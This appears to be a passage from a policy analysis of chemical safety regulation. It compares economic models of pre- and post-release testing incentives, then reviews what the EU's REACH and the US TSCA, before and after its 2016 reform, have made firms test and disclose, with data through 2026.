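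The agency also has to know what to ask for. Drug regulators have an advantage because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, they usually know where to look for most of the risk. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have established ways of measuring the damage. A firm still has the same reasons as before to stay ignorant of any dangers that the agency's listed tests don't cover.

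Regulatory powers that begin only after release do not replace a duty to test. Figueroa and colleagues model a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and looking for harm in it. Once the product is on sale, a regulator can investigate, impose a fine if there is proof of harm, or try to ban the product. They find that rules that lead the regulator to the right decisions after release leave the firm no reason to look for harm beforehand. If the expected harm is not large, the regulator allows a product whose danger is unknown, so finding harm would only expose the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products of unknown danger. The firm could avoid the ban by showing how much harm its product does, but the fine would then take all its profit.

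Getting firms to look for dangers requires accepting worse decisions after release. The law could allow bans without proof when the expected harm is small, or limit fines when it is large. This may be worthwhile where firms can investigate more cheaply than regulators. Figueroa and colleagues think this is true of digital platforms, but that the reverse is true of aerospace, where methods for assessing harm are well established. When firms race for a market, each spends less on looking for harm than a monopolist would, but more firms are looking.

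### Learning before and after release

Some dangers show up only in use, so a government must also decide how much to learn before release and how much afterwards. In a 2022 *Management Science* paper, Henry and colleagues compare approval, withdrawal and liability in a model where evidence arrives both before and after release.

In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Let *q* be the probability that it is good. Before release, the firm pays a steady cost while it tests. Everyone sees the results, which are noisy but tend to raise *q* if the product is good and lower it if it is bad. After release, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different speed, and is free to collect. Society then gains *G* a year if the product is good and loses *L* a year if it is bad. Withdrawing the product is free and permanent.

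A planner who cared only about society would use three cut-offs for *q*: a low one for abandoning the tests, a high one for releasing the product, and one in between for withdrawing it. Doubts about a product still in testing cost only research money, whereas doubts about a product on sale may mean that it is hurting people, so the planner withdraws a product at a level of *q* that would still justify more tests. The withdrawal cut-off *z* satisfies

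*z/(1 − z) = (L/G) × (k − 1)/(k + 1)*, where *k = √(1 + 4r/μ)*.

Here *r* is the rate at which society discounts the future, and *μ* measures how fast evidence arrives after release. If *L* and *G* are equal and sales produce no evidence, the planner withdraws the product once the probability that it is good falls below one half. This cut-off falls to one third if *μ* is half of *r*, and to one sixth if *μ* is 3.2 times *r*. When evidence arrives quickly, it is worth keeping a doubtful product on sale a little longer to learn whether it is good.

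The firm in the model earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, because buyers cannot tell the difference. Without any law, it would release the product immediately without testing it and never withdraw it. Its profit may also be smaller than the benefit to society, as when a vaccine protects people who did not buy it. This gap, called the spillover, largely determines which rule works best.

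When there is no spillover, strict liability for the full harm is enough, because the firm's gains and losses match society's. When there is a spillover, a firm that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit gives up testing too soon, releases too late and withdraws too early. The best level of damages is then lower than the harm, but even at that level the firm gives up testing too soon, and it releases too early rather than too late.

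A power to order withdrawal affects testing and release differently from damages, even if both take the product off the market at the same point. A firm that faces only withdrawal pays nothing for the harm done before then, so it has more to gain from reaching the market and tests for longer. When tests are cheap, it also releases the product earlier.

Under approval, the regulator sets the cut-offs for release and withdrawal, and the firm decides only how long to keep testing. If the spillover is small, the firm tests a poor product for too long, because a lucky run of results would let it sell that product at a profit. Adding some liability corrects this, and the regulator can keep both cut-offs at their ideal levels. If the spillover is large, the firm gives up too soon. The regulator should then approve on weaker evidence and tolerate more bad news before ordering withdrawal, and the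 law should remove liability. A government that could use only one system should choose liability for products with small spillovers and approval for those with large ones.

Henry and colleagues find a similar pattern in practice. Ordinary consumer products, which they judge to have little spillover, are governed mainly by liability and drugs mainly by approval, with aircraft in between. New drugs take an average of twelve years to get from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval, but the Boeing 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight. The ranking by spillover is their own judgement, and light checks on aircraft could reflect industry influence or a shortage of inspectors as easily as good policy. A 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The US government grounded the 737 MAX only after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

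### Whether a release can be undone

Early release with withdrawal works best when harm builds up gradually and stops once sales stop. The case for it is stronger if delay is harmful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Henry and colleagues argued for approving products against the disease earlier, learning more from their use and lifting liability.

Another simple example shows how much depends on reversibility. A product is worth 5 a year to its users, apart from any harm, and has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A year of either tests or sales would show whether it is. Waiting for the tests loses 5 in benefits. If a dangerous product does harm of 10 a year and the harm ends with the sales, early release has an expected harm of 1 and is better than waiting. But if a year of sales would lead to harm of 100, because the substance stays in groundwater for decades or because the harm comes as one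 disaster, the expected harm is 10 and waiting is better. The two options break even when a year of sales would lead to harm of 50.

In an appendix, Henry and colleagues model harm that happens all at once. As long as no accident happens, everyone grows more confident that the product is good. If a bad product causes an accident once in five years on average, five years without one lower the probability that the product is bad from 10% to about 4%, even though all the harm may still be to come. The firm has no reason to withdraw the product before the accident, and withdrawing it afterwards cannot undo the harm. Only approval and liability help in this case, and liability fails if the firm is judgment-proof.

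Many products fall between these cases because a regulator can undo their release, but only at some expense. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities, such as company mergers, that are costly to reverse and whose side effects become clearer only after they begin. It analyzes when a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen a case, even though new evidence would then go unused.

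Learning from use also requires somebody to collect the evidence. Henry and colleagues assume that everyone sees every result. They defend this assumption for drugs on the grounds that companies must disclose trial results and later side effects, but they describe the monitoring of drugs after approval as unreliable. Companies may sell an industrial solvent for years without anyone learning about its dangers unless a law requires somebody to track what happens to its users.

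## What did REACH make firms test and disclose?

When the European Commission began planning REACH, little public data existed on the safety of most chemicals on sale. In 1999 the European Chemicals Bureau, then the EU's office for chemical data, looked for published test results on the chemicals Europe made or imported in the largest volumes. It found a full basic set of results for 14% of them and none for 21%. REACH (Regulation 1907/2006) addressed this gap with a rule known as "no data, no market", under which a company may not make, import or sell a substance in amounts of one tonne a year or more unless it has registered that substance.

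### From tonnage to dossier

A company that makes trichloroethylene, for example, a solvent that removes grease from metal parts, must first add up its annual tonnage, which determines the data it must provide. Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure, but it is much easier to measure. Each tonnage band adds to the requirements of the band below, so a company making more than 1,000 tonnes a year must meet every requirement in the table.

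| Tonnes a year, per company | Annex | Main data added | Last deadline for existing chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | VII | Physical properties, irritation, skin allergy, a mutation test in bacteria, short-term toxicity, harm to water fleas and algae | May 2018 |
| 10–100 | VIII | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, more mutation tests, toxicity to fish, a report on controlling the risks | May 2018 |
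| 100–1,000 | IX | A 90-day animal study, a study of effects on the unborn, long-term toxicity to aquatic life | May 2013 |
| Over 1,000 | X | A second study of effects on the unborn, a study of fertility and offspring, occasionally a cancer study | November 2010 |

The staggered deadlines gave laboratories time and covered the largest volumes first. Known carcinogens had to meet the 2010 deadline at volumes of one tonne or more. Trichloroethylene was therefore in the first group both for its volume and as a known carcinogen.

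Even the top band does not routinely include a cancer study. ECHA can require one only if human exposure is widespread or prolonged and other tests have already shown warning signs. In the lowest band, a company registering an existing chemical that showed no sign of danger had to supply only physical data. The law treats animal tests as a last resort. Before running the animal studies in the two upper bands, a company must propose them to ECHA, which asks whether anyone already has the data.

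Companies that make the same substance must register it jointly. One of them files the shared test data, and the others file their own details and pay for access to the data. They must divide the costs fairly, and nobody may repeat a test on vertebrate animals that someone else has already done. Newcomers first send ECHA an inquiry to learn who has already registered the substance. ECHA received 5,131 such inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

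Sharing a study saves each company more when more companies register the same substance. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) list 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, about three per substance. Ethanol had 214 registrations between 1 and 100 tonnes, so its makers could split the cost of a study many ways. The maker of an obscure dye ingredient might have to pay the whole cost.

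Once the dossier arrives, ECHA has three weeks to check that it is complete, and the company may go ahead if it hears no objection. ECHA checks that the company has supplied something under every heading and paid its fee, but by law this check does not cover the quality of the data. In 2025, ECHA received 13,978 new and updated dossiers and examined 31% of them by hand. It issued 13,600 acceptances and 151 refusals.

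National inspectors enforce the rule and often find imports that break it. CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026), a consultancy's summary of ECHA's figures for 2021 to 2025, reports more than 20,000 inspections, in which 32% of the imported mixtures checked broke the registration rules. Inspectors tend to look where they expect violations, so the rate for all imported mixtures may be lower.

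By the last deadline, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances in nearly 90,000 registrations, according to the trade-press report *Last REACH Registration Period Completed* in CHEManager. The Commission had expected about 30,000. The number has grown slowly since then, and ECHA recorded 362 newly registered substances in 2025.

### What authorities do with the data

ECHA and national governments can use registrations to demand missing data, list a substance as dangerous, require permission for its use or restrict it. The next table shows how long each step takes and its recent output, using data from ECHA and CIRS Group.

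| Step | Time allowed or usual | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance check of a dossier | 12 months to a draft decision, then comments, then time to run the tests | 1,198 decisions, 2021–2025 |
| Evaluation of a suspect substance | 12 months to request more data | 12 decisions in 2025 |
| Candidate List | About five months from a formal proposal | 44 additions, 2021–2025 |
| Authorisation | 10 months for expert opinions, then 3 for a draft decision | Opinions on 40 uses in 2025 |
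| Restriction | Up to 12 months to prepare, 12 for expert opinions, 3 for a draft law | 11 opinions, 2021–2025 |

A compliance check examines whether the dossier meets the requirements for its tonnage band. In a substance evaluation, a national authority that suspects a danger can also ask for tests that no annex requires. This partly answers the objection that a firm may stay ignorant of whatever a standard list of tests leaves out. About half of the evaluations in CIRS Group's summary led to requests for more information, mostly about persistence in the environment, hormonal effects and mutations. But governments opened only about seven new evaluations a year.

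The Candidate List names substances of very high concern. Once a substance is listed, a company that sells an article containing more than 0.1% of it must tell its business customers, and any consumer who asks, that the article contains it. The EU listed trichloroethylene as a carcinogen in June 2010. By 2026 the list had 253 entries.

Firms need permission to use a candidate substance only after the Commission moves it to a second, much shorter list, which had 59 entries after an update in 2022. Trichloroethylene joined that list in April 2013. From April 2016, companies could use it only if they had permission or had applied for it by October 2014, apart from exempt uses such as converting it into other chemicals. This cut-off came nearly six years after the solvent became a candidate, though its links to cancer had been under study for decades.

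Applications for chromium(VI) compounds, which plating firms use to protect metal, have since overwhelmed the authorisation system. They made up nearly 90% of the roughly 230 applications between 2021 and 2025. Suppliers had at first applied on behalf of their customers. After a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, customers applied one by one and a severe backlog followed, according to CIRS Group. In April 2025 ECHA proposed an EU-wide restriction on these compounds. By then applications had slowed to 14 uses in the year, and the committees were working through the backlog.

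A restriction limits or bans a use for every company at once. The authorities bear the burden of proving that the risk is unacceptable, much as they do under TSCA. REACH therefore puts the burden on firms for data and authorisation, but not for most bans. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six in the final stages.

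The deadlines are more realistic for small cases than for large ones. In January 2023 five countries proposed to restrict PFAS, a group of thousands of highly persistent chemicals found in products such as pans and firefighting foam. The committees had 12 months to give their opinions, but almost three years later they had not finished.

### How good are the dossiers?

ECHA first looked closely at the quality of registrations through compliance checks, and many fell short. In 2018 it checked 286 registrations and asked for more safety information in 211 of them (74%), according to its findings as reported by Food Packaging Forum (2019). The agency had aimed many of these checks at substances it was already worried about, so the 74% is a poor guide to the average registration.

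In a broader test, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and Federal Environment Agency systematically reviewed the dossiers for about 1,800 substances registered at over 1,000 tonnes. For each major health and environmental requirement, reviewers decided whether the dossier met it, failed it or was too complex to judge on a first reading. In results from 2015, 58% of the dossiers failed at least one requirement. Almost all the others were too complex to judge, mainly because the company had argued that it did not need to run the standard test. In a 2018 follow-up, reviewers examined these arguments more closely. They judged about a third of the cases non-compliant and a similar share compliant, and could not settle the rest.

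Companies have two main ways to avoid a standard test. One is read-across, in which a company infers the toxicity of its substance from tests on a similar one. The other is a waiver, in which it argues that a test is unnecessary or impossible, for instance because nobody is exposed. In a 2020 ECHA analysis, 63% of substances had at least one requirement filled by read-across and 50% had at least one waiver. REACH allows both, but there is dispute over how well companies justify them. A small change in a molecule can greatly change its effects, so a company that chooses a convenient substance for read-across may make its own look safer than it is.

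Cefic, the European chemical industry's main association, has defended the companies. The law requires them to avoid animal tests wherever they can, and read-across is the obvious way to do it. ECHA published its framework for judging read-across only in 2015, after the first two deadlines, so companies had filed their largest dossiers without knowing what evidence would satisfy the agency. Some disagreements are also scientific. These points explain weak justifications better than they explain blanks or out-of-date files. In 2019 Cefic began a voluntary programme in which members re-examined and improved their dossiers.

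In June 2019 the Commission proposed raising the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check in each tonnage band from 5% to 20% (European Commission, *Chemicals*, 2019). It adopted the change the next year, with deadlines of 2023 for substances above 100 tonnes and 2027 for the rest. Because several companies often register the same substance, the new minimum meant checking about 30% of all registered substances, according to ALTEX (2019), a journal on alternatives to animal testing.

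Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) reports that ECHA had checked 15,500 registrations by the end of 2024, 23% of the total, covering 3,200 substances. The share was 34% for substances above 100 tonnes. According to CIRS Group, many dossiers are still substantially non-compliant, and toxicity data are severely lacking for nanoforms, the very small particles of a substance that may behave differently from the bulk material. ECHA's announcement, reprinted in Certifico's *Report on the operation of REACH and CLP 2026* (2026), lists poor data and companies' failure to update their registrations on time among the obstacles.

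More checks have a limited effect, because a company loses little by waiting for one. Suppose a missing study costs €400,000 and the only consequence of leaving it out is an order to run it. The expected cost of leaving it out is €20,000 with a 5% chance of a check and €80,000 with a 20% chance, both far less than running the study. Even if a check were certain, the company would gain by paying later, and it could normally keep selling the substance in the meantime. Fines could change this calculation, but national governments set and collect them. In 2025, when companies failed to respond to its decisions, ECHA passed every case to national inspectors, who decided what to do next.

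ECHA's capacity is another limit. It completed 190 compliance checks in 2025 against a target of 200, and blamed staffing changes and IT problems. It also finished reviewing companies' responses to 180 earlier decisions. Checking a dossier, ordering a test, running the study and reviewing the results may take several years in total.

### What it cost

In its 2003 impact assessment, the Commission forecast that REACH would cost the chemical industry €2.3 billion over eleven years, more than half of it for testing. In the most pessimistic scenario of a study for the Federation of German Industries, Germany could lose more than two million jobs under an early version of the plan. In 2009, shortly before large-scale registration began, the toxicologists Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida estimated that testing alone could cost €9.5 billion over ten years.

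The Commission's 2018 review of REACH estimated that registration cost roughly €2.5 billion for the 2010 and 2013 deadlines together. That was more than the Commission had forecast for the entire programme, even though fewer substances than expected had been registered and the 2018 deadline was still ahead. Much of the extra cost was organisational, because companies that had never worked together had to find each other, agree who owned which study and negotiate the price of access. A cost-sharing rule reduces spending on laboratory work, but some of the saving goes to lawyers and consultants.

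The official forecast was therefore too low, but it was much closer than the most alarming ones. Costs stayed below those higher forecasts partly because companies relied heavily on old data, read-across and waivers, and so ran fewer new tests than Hartung and Rovida expected. The same practices weakened the dossiers, and REACH would have cost more if regulators had strictly enforced its data requirements from 2010.

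Small companies pay reduced fees, and some claim the discount without qualifying. ECHA issued 408 decisions on company size in 2025, working about a year behind the submissions. From February 2027, new rules will require companies to show that they qualify before they receive the discount.

### The revision that did not happen

The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH and then postponed the proposal several times. *Projects & Resources*, a summary by the industry body European Outdoor Group, lists stronger compliance checks, simpler authorisation and a safety margin for people exposed to many chemicals at once among the changes under discussion. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer of proposed laws, rejected a first version in September 2025, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

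On 27 April 2026 the EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the Commission would not propose a revision of REACH. Chemical makers were struggling with high energy costs and Asian competition, and Roswall said it was the wrong time to reopen the law, AFP's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules* reports. The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that civil society groups opposed it and that the Commission may still make minor changes by committee procedure, without a new law. In August 2026 The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* reported that observers still expected no major change soon.

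This leaves the incentive to file a poor dossier largely unchanged. A Commission spokesperson told the industry magazine C&I, in *EU REACH regulation*, that work would continue on simplifying REACH by other means and on enforcement against non-compliant imports.

### New knowledge or old data?

A company could satisfy a REACH data requirement with an old study, a new study or an argument that it needed neither. Only a new study adds a test result that nobody had before, but an old one can matter a great deal to people outside the company, because many studies sat in company files before REACH. ECHA now publishes summaries of them in a free database, along with the hazard labels that companies give their own products. The label inventory grew from 170,000 substances to 360,000, according to CIRS Group. The full study reports generally stay with their owners, so an outside toxicologist can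 read a summary of a result but often cannot check it.

For trichloroethylene and many other high-volume chemicals with long histories of study, registration mostly gathered what scientists already knew. For less familiar substances, the dossiers often contain predictions based on similar molecules. These predictions organise existing knowledge and sometimes extend it, but they cannot reveal an effect that the similar molecules lack.

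Most of the new testing that authorities can trace to REACH came after registration. Between 2021 and 2025, ECHA issued 1,198 compliance decisions demanding 6,693 additional pieces of information, about 5.6 per decision. In 2025 it also sent 70 draft decisions on companies' own proposals for animal tests. By the end of 2024 it had checked roughly one in seven registered substances. Companies also ran tests to complete their first dossiers, especially the cheaper tests in the lower tonnage bands. Some of the 6,693 demands will have led to better explanations instead of new experiments.

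The new data do not always reveal a danger. In 2025 ECHA finished three reassessments of chemicals after companies supplied information it had required following its checks, and each time it concluded that no further action was needed. The agency also screened 119 substances that companies had either newly registered above 100 tonnes or moved into that range, and found that 18 might need classification or restriction.

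Britain offers a partial comparison. It copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU, but gave firms with existing EU registrations more time to supply the data. Most British dossiers submitted by the end of 2025 contained little information, according to *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* by the Health and Safety Executive, which runs the system. Many firms did not file the data before they had to, although they had often already paid for access to it in the EU.

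On this evidence, REACH in its first decade mainly led to disclosure. It made existing results on more than 20,000 substances public in one place and showed how many gaps remained. It produced new knowledge more slowly, chiefly when ECHA reviewed a dossier, found the evidence inadequate and ordered tests. ECHA has done this much more often for chemicals above 100 tonnes than for the thousands below that threshold.

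## What did TSCA make firms test and disclose?

Under REACH, the data a firm must supply depend on how much of a substance it makes or imports. The 1976 version of TSCA mainly required firms to submit data they already had, and EPA had to justify each demand for more. Congress rewrote much of the law in 2016, so its record covers forty years under the old rules and ten under the new ones.

### The 1976 law

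TSCA let companies go on making the chemicals already in EPA's inventory without any review. A company that wanted to make or import any other chemical had to send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. The notice described the chemical, its expected volume and uses, and how much of it might reach workers or the environment. If EPA took no action within the 90 days, the company could begin production, and the chemical then joined the inventory.

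EPA could limit or ban a new chemical if it had too little information to judge the chemical and either suspected an unreasonable risk or expected large-scale production and exposure. It usually negotiated a consent order instead, in which the company agreed, for example, to give workers gloves or keep the chemical out of rivers. Some orders required tests once production passed a set volume. A consent order bound only the company that signed it, so EPA could follow it with a significant new use rule, which required other companies to notify the agency before exceeding the same limits.

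EPA needed a formal rule to make companies test an existing chemical or to restrict it. Restrictions ranged from a warning label to a ban, subject to the least-burdensome condition. Companies also had to report any evidence that a product posed a substantial risk. That duty covered only what they knew, so a firm that never tested had nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell found the same drawback in compulsory disclosure.

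### Evidence before data

To require testing, EPA usually had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk. This requirement was nearly circular for a chemical that nobody had studied, because EPA needed evidence of danger to demand the tests that would reveal it. In 1988 a federal appeals court eased the problem by ruling that EPA needed more than a theoretical basis for suspicion but did not have to show that harm was likely, so worrying results from a similar molecule might be enough.

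The other ground, large-scale production and exposure, let EPA require tests without any sign of toxicity. But the agency often lacked exposure figures too, and might have to write one rule to collect them and another to order the tests. EPA officials told GAO that a test rule took two to ten years to finish. It could cost the agency hundreds of thousands of dollars, about as much as some of the tests cost a company. By 2009 EPA had required tests on only about 200 chemicals.

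EPA's voluntary testing programme covered more than ten times as many chemicals as its test rules had in three decades. In 1998 EPA found that only 7% of the chemicals sold in the largest volumes had a full basic set of public test results and that 43% had none. It then invited companies to supply the missing data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in amounts of a million pounds or more a year, and said it would write test rules for any that nobody volunteered to cover. Companies took on most of them. By 2009 more than 200 still had no volunteer, and GAO doubted that the data on the others would be complete or on time.

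### Screening new chemicals without tests

Companies introduced about 700 new chemicals a year, and TSCA did not require them to test any. EPA estimated that about 15% of premanufacture notices included health or safety data and that most contained no test data of any kind. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so few companies ran them voluntarily.

EPA filled the gap with models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. For example, a reviewer who sees a reactive group of atoms known to damage DNA can flag the new molecule as a possible carcinogen. GAO reported in 2005 that the models were not always accurate, and that predictions of general health effects depended on finding a similar, already tested chemical. A company could also raise production or add uses after the review, usually without telling EPA, so the exposure estimate could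 become outdated.

EPA defended its models as a screening tool. Based on limited validation studies, it believed that they raised false alarms more often than they missed a danger. Screening was also cheap and fast. By 2005 the agency had reviewed more than 40,000 new substances, and companies had made only about half of them. If every notice had required tests, about half of the spending would have gone on chemicals that never reached the market. EPA had also secured limits on, or the withdrawal of, about 3,500 new chemicals by then, roughly a tenth of those it had reviewed.

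The models resemble the read-across that companies use under REACH, except that under TSCA the agency chose the comparison, so companies could not pick a convenient one. It is still hard to tell how well the screening worked, because for most new chemicals nobody later ran tests to check the predictions.

The public saw little of this material. About 95% of notices contained information the company claimed was confidential, and EPA lacked the staff to challenge most claims. EPA generally could not share confidential data even with state regulators, some of whom wanted it to plan emergency responses to chemical accidents. TSCA had no equivalent in this period to ECHA's free database of study summaries.

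### The asbestos ban

In TSCA's first 33 years, EPA used it to issue rules controlling only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals: PCBs (once common in electrical equipment), the propellants in aerosol cans, dioxin, asbestos, and chromium(VI) in cooling towers. Congress itself had ordered the PCB ban. EPA spent ten years preparing the rule on asbestos, which causes lung cancer. The rule would have phased out nearly all products containing asbestos by 1997.

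Manufacturers challenged the rule, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but held that EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing, skipping options in between such as warning labels or limits on some products. Under the least-burdensome condition, the agency had to start with the mildest option, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only if the mild one left an unreasonable risk.

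EPA's own figures show why the court wanted more detail. The agency expected the whole rule to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450–800 million, or about $2–5 million per life. But the ban on asbestos pipe alone would have cost $128–227 million to save three lives. The court also faulted EPA for giving too little thought to the dangers of substitutes, including whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often. EPA had counted lives saved only up to 2000, and the court would not let it rely heavily on later benefits it had not estimated. Asbestos cancers usually appear decades after exposure, so this made it harder to justify the kind of rule needed to prevent slow harms.

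The decision was arguably a fair reading of what Congress wrote, and some of the bans were poor value. But its effect went well beyond those bans, as EPA did not restrict another existing chemical under this power until 2019, after Congress had changed the law. If decades of research on asbestos could not support a ban, the agency had little to gain from a long fight for data on a less familiar chemical. The European Union, meanwhile, banned almost all uses of asbestos.

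### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which passed with bipartisan support, changed each part of the old system.

| | 1976 law | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | The company could start after 90 days unless EPA acted | The company must wait for EPA to make a finding on risk |
| Tests | EPA needed a formal rule | EPA can also issue an order |
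| Existing chemicals | No duty to review them | EPA must keep a rolling list of evaluations under way |
| Restrictions | The least burdensome that would protect people adequately | Whatever is necessary to remove the unreasonable risk |
| Fees | Small charges on notices | Up to 25% of the cost of running the law |

When EPA evaluates an existing chemical, it must now publish the scope within six months and finish within three years, or three and a half with an extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year and issue a final one within two, though it may extend these deadlines too. EPA may not consider cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, but it must consider cost when choosing how to regulate it. The amendments gave EPA something close to a veto over new chemicals, but still did not require firms to submit a standard set of data on which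 EPA could base its decision.

### Evaluations and rules

EPA started with ten chemicals. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), it published the scopes on time but finished only the methylene chloride evaluation by the deadline, and the other nine were two to seven months late. The rules took much longer. The table gives the status in June 2026 from *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's review, with an updated entry for methylene chloride.

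| Chemical | Evaluation finished | Final rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylene chloride | June 2020 | May 2024 | Court struck it down in September |
| 1-Bromopropane | August 2020 | None | Proposed in 2024 |
| HBCD (flame retardants) | September 2020 | None | Nothing proposed |
| Carbon tetrachloride | November 2020 | December 2024 | EPA plans to amend it |
| Trichloroethylene | November 2020 | December 2024 | In court, and EPA is reconsidering part of it |
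| Perchloroethylene | December 2020 | December 2024 | EPA plans to amend it |
| N-methylpyrrolidone | December 2020 | None | Proposed in 2024 |
| 1,4-Dioxane | December 2020 | None | EPA is reconsidering the evaluation |
| Asbestos still in use | December 2020 | March 2024 | In court |
| Pigment Violet 29 | January 2021 | None | Proposed in 2025 |

All five final rules came more than a year late. The process remains slow even for a well-studied chemical like trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent that European firms have needed permission to use since 2016.

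EPA began evaluating another 20 chemicals in December 2019 and should have finished by mid-2023. By June 2026 it had finished ten, and it is under a court order to complete the others by 31 December 2026. At the end of June it had not published even a draft evaluation for seven of the remaining ten. Including two evaluations that manufacturers requested, EPA had evaluated 22 chemicals in the ten years since the reform, while the inventory lists about 42,000 substances as active. EPA had not yet proposed rules for 14 of the chemicals it had found to present an unreasonable risk, in some cases only for particular uses.

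GAO traced part of the delay to policy changes. In evaluations finished under the first Trump administration, EPA made a separate finding for each use of a chemical and generally assumed that workers wore protective equipment. The Biden administration reopened those evaluations in 2021. It decided to make one finding for each chemical as a whole and to stop assuming that workers always wore the equipment, since some are self-employed and some employers break the rules. The second Trump administration has since moved back toward the earlier approach, and in September 2025 it proposed rewriting the evaluation procedure.

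### Orders to test

The power to order tests was meant to solve an old problem: EPA needed evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would provide that evidence. EPA no longer has to write a rule to require tests, but it must still justify each order. In 2022 it ordered seven companies to study the long-term effects of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, an industrial solvent. An industry group, the Vinyl Institute, sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court threw the order out, as E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* reports. It was the first court ruling on what EPA must show to justify a test order. The court found that EPA had not supported its need for the tests with substantial evidence in the record as a whole. An agency can meet that standard by explaining what it knows and what information is missing, without proving that a chemical is dangerous. This is still a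 much heavier burden than under REACH, where tonnage alone is usually enough to require tests.

EPA has issued no test orders since October 2024. Duvall and colleagues expect none for the five chemicals the agency selected for evaluation in December 2024 until companies submit their existing studies. The rule requiring those studies covers 16 chemicals in all, and companies now have until May 2027 to submit them.

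A separate rule requires companies to report what they know about the PFAS they have made or imported since 2011. EPA has postponed it repeatedly, and reporting may not begin until the end of January 2027. The Senate voted down a Democratic attempt in August to bring the date forward (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Both rules require companies to report only existing information, which EPA could demand even under the 1976 law.

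### The queue for new chemicals

The required finding has had a larger effect on new chemicals. Before 2016, EPA made a formal determination on about a fifth of the submissions it received, and companies could proceed with the rest once the 90 days ran out. EPA now has to decide every case. In the first half of 2026, it found only 13 submissions unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. In every other review that reached a decision, it found that the chemical or its new use might present such a risk, so the company can proceed only under an order setting conditions.

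EPA's review of new chemicals has also become slow. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. EPA's backlog was 571 cases in June 2026, down from 584 in January. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main association, uses a narrower count, and found that of 453 new chemicals under review, 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited for more than a year. The council is an interested party, but its figures fit GAO's. Companies often agree to give EPA more time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, so a missed deadline does not always mean that the company objected. Refusing might bring a quicker decision on worse terms.

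EPA mainly blames a shortage of staff and money. Its budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level from 2016 to 2022, while the number of formal decisions it had to make on new chemicals rose about fivefold. Fees were supposed to cover up to a quarter of the programme's costs, but at first they covered about 13% of a cost estimate that EPA itself called artificially low. GAO agreed that resources mattered but also faulted EPA's management for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep the scientists it needed. In January 2025 GAO recommended that EPA track the programme's performance more systematically. As of February 2026, the responsible division had not done so, according to GAO. EPA's budget request for 2027 would cut about 61 full-time posts from its TSCA work.

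### The courts and Congress in late 2026

In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, decided on 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and degreasers. The same court had overturned the asbestos ban. The methylene chloride rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including an average exposure limit of 2 parts per million over a working day, compared with 25 in the existing workplace standard (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court held that EPA should have judged each use separately and that the agency lacked evidence for assuming that workers wore no protective equipment. It also stressed that the law permits restrictions only to the extent necessary to remove an unreasonable risk.

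*EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that EPA had already told the court in May 2025 that it was abandoning two of its legal positions. There was little dispute about the danger, since the first Trump administration's evaluation had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the solvent's 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). In 2026 the court wanted a separate case for each use of the solvent, as it had for each asbestos product in 1991. Congress had deleted the least-burdensome condition in between, but EPA still has to gather evidence on each of the dozens of uses of a general-purpose chemical.

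Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to have wide effects. She points out that TSCA's substantial-evidence test is stricter than the one that applies to most federal rules, and that EPA cannot dismiss information in its record without strong reasons. Her law firm advises chemical companies, but other rules are clearly at risk, because EPA had also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment when it revised its findings on trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. Of these, only the perchloroethylene case is before the same court, and other appeals courts need not follow the ruling.

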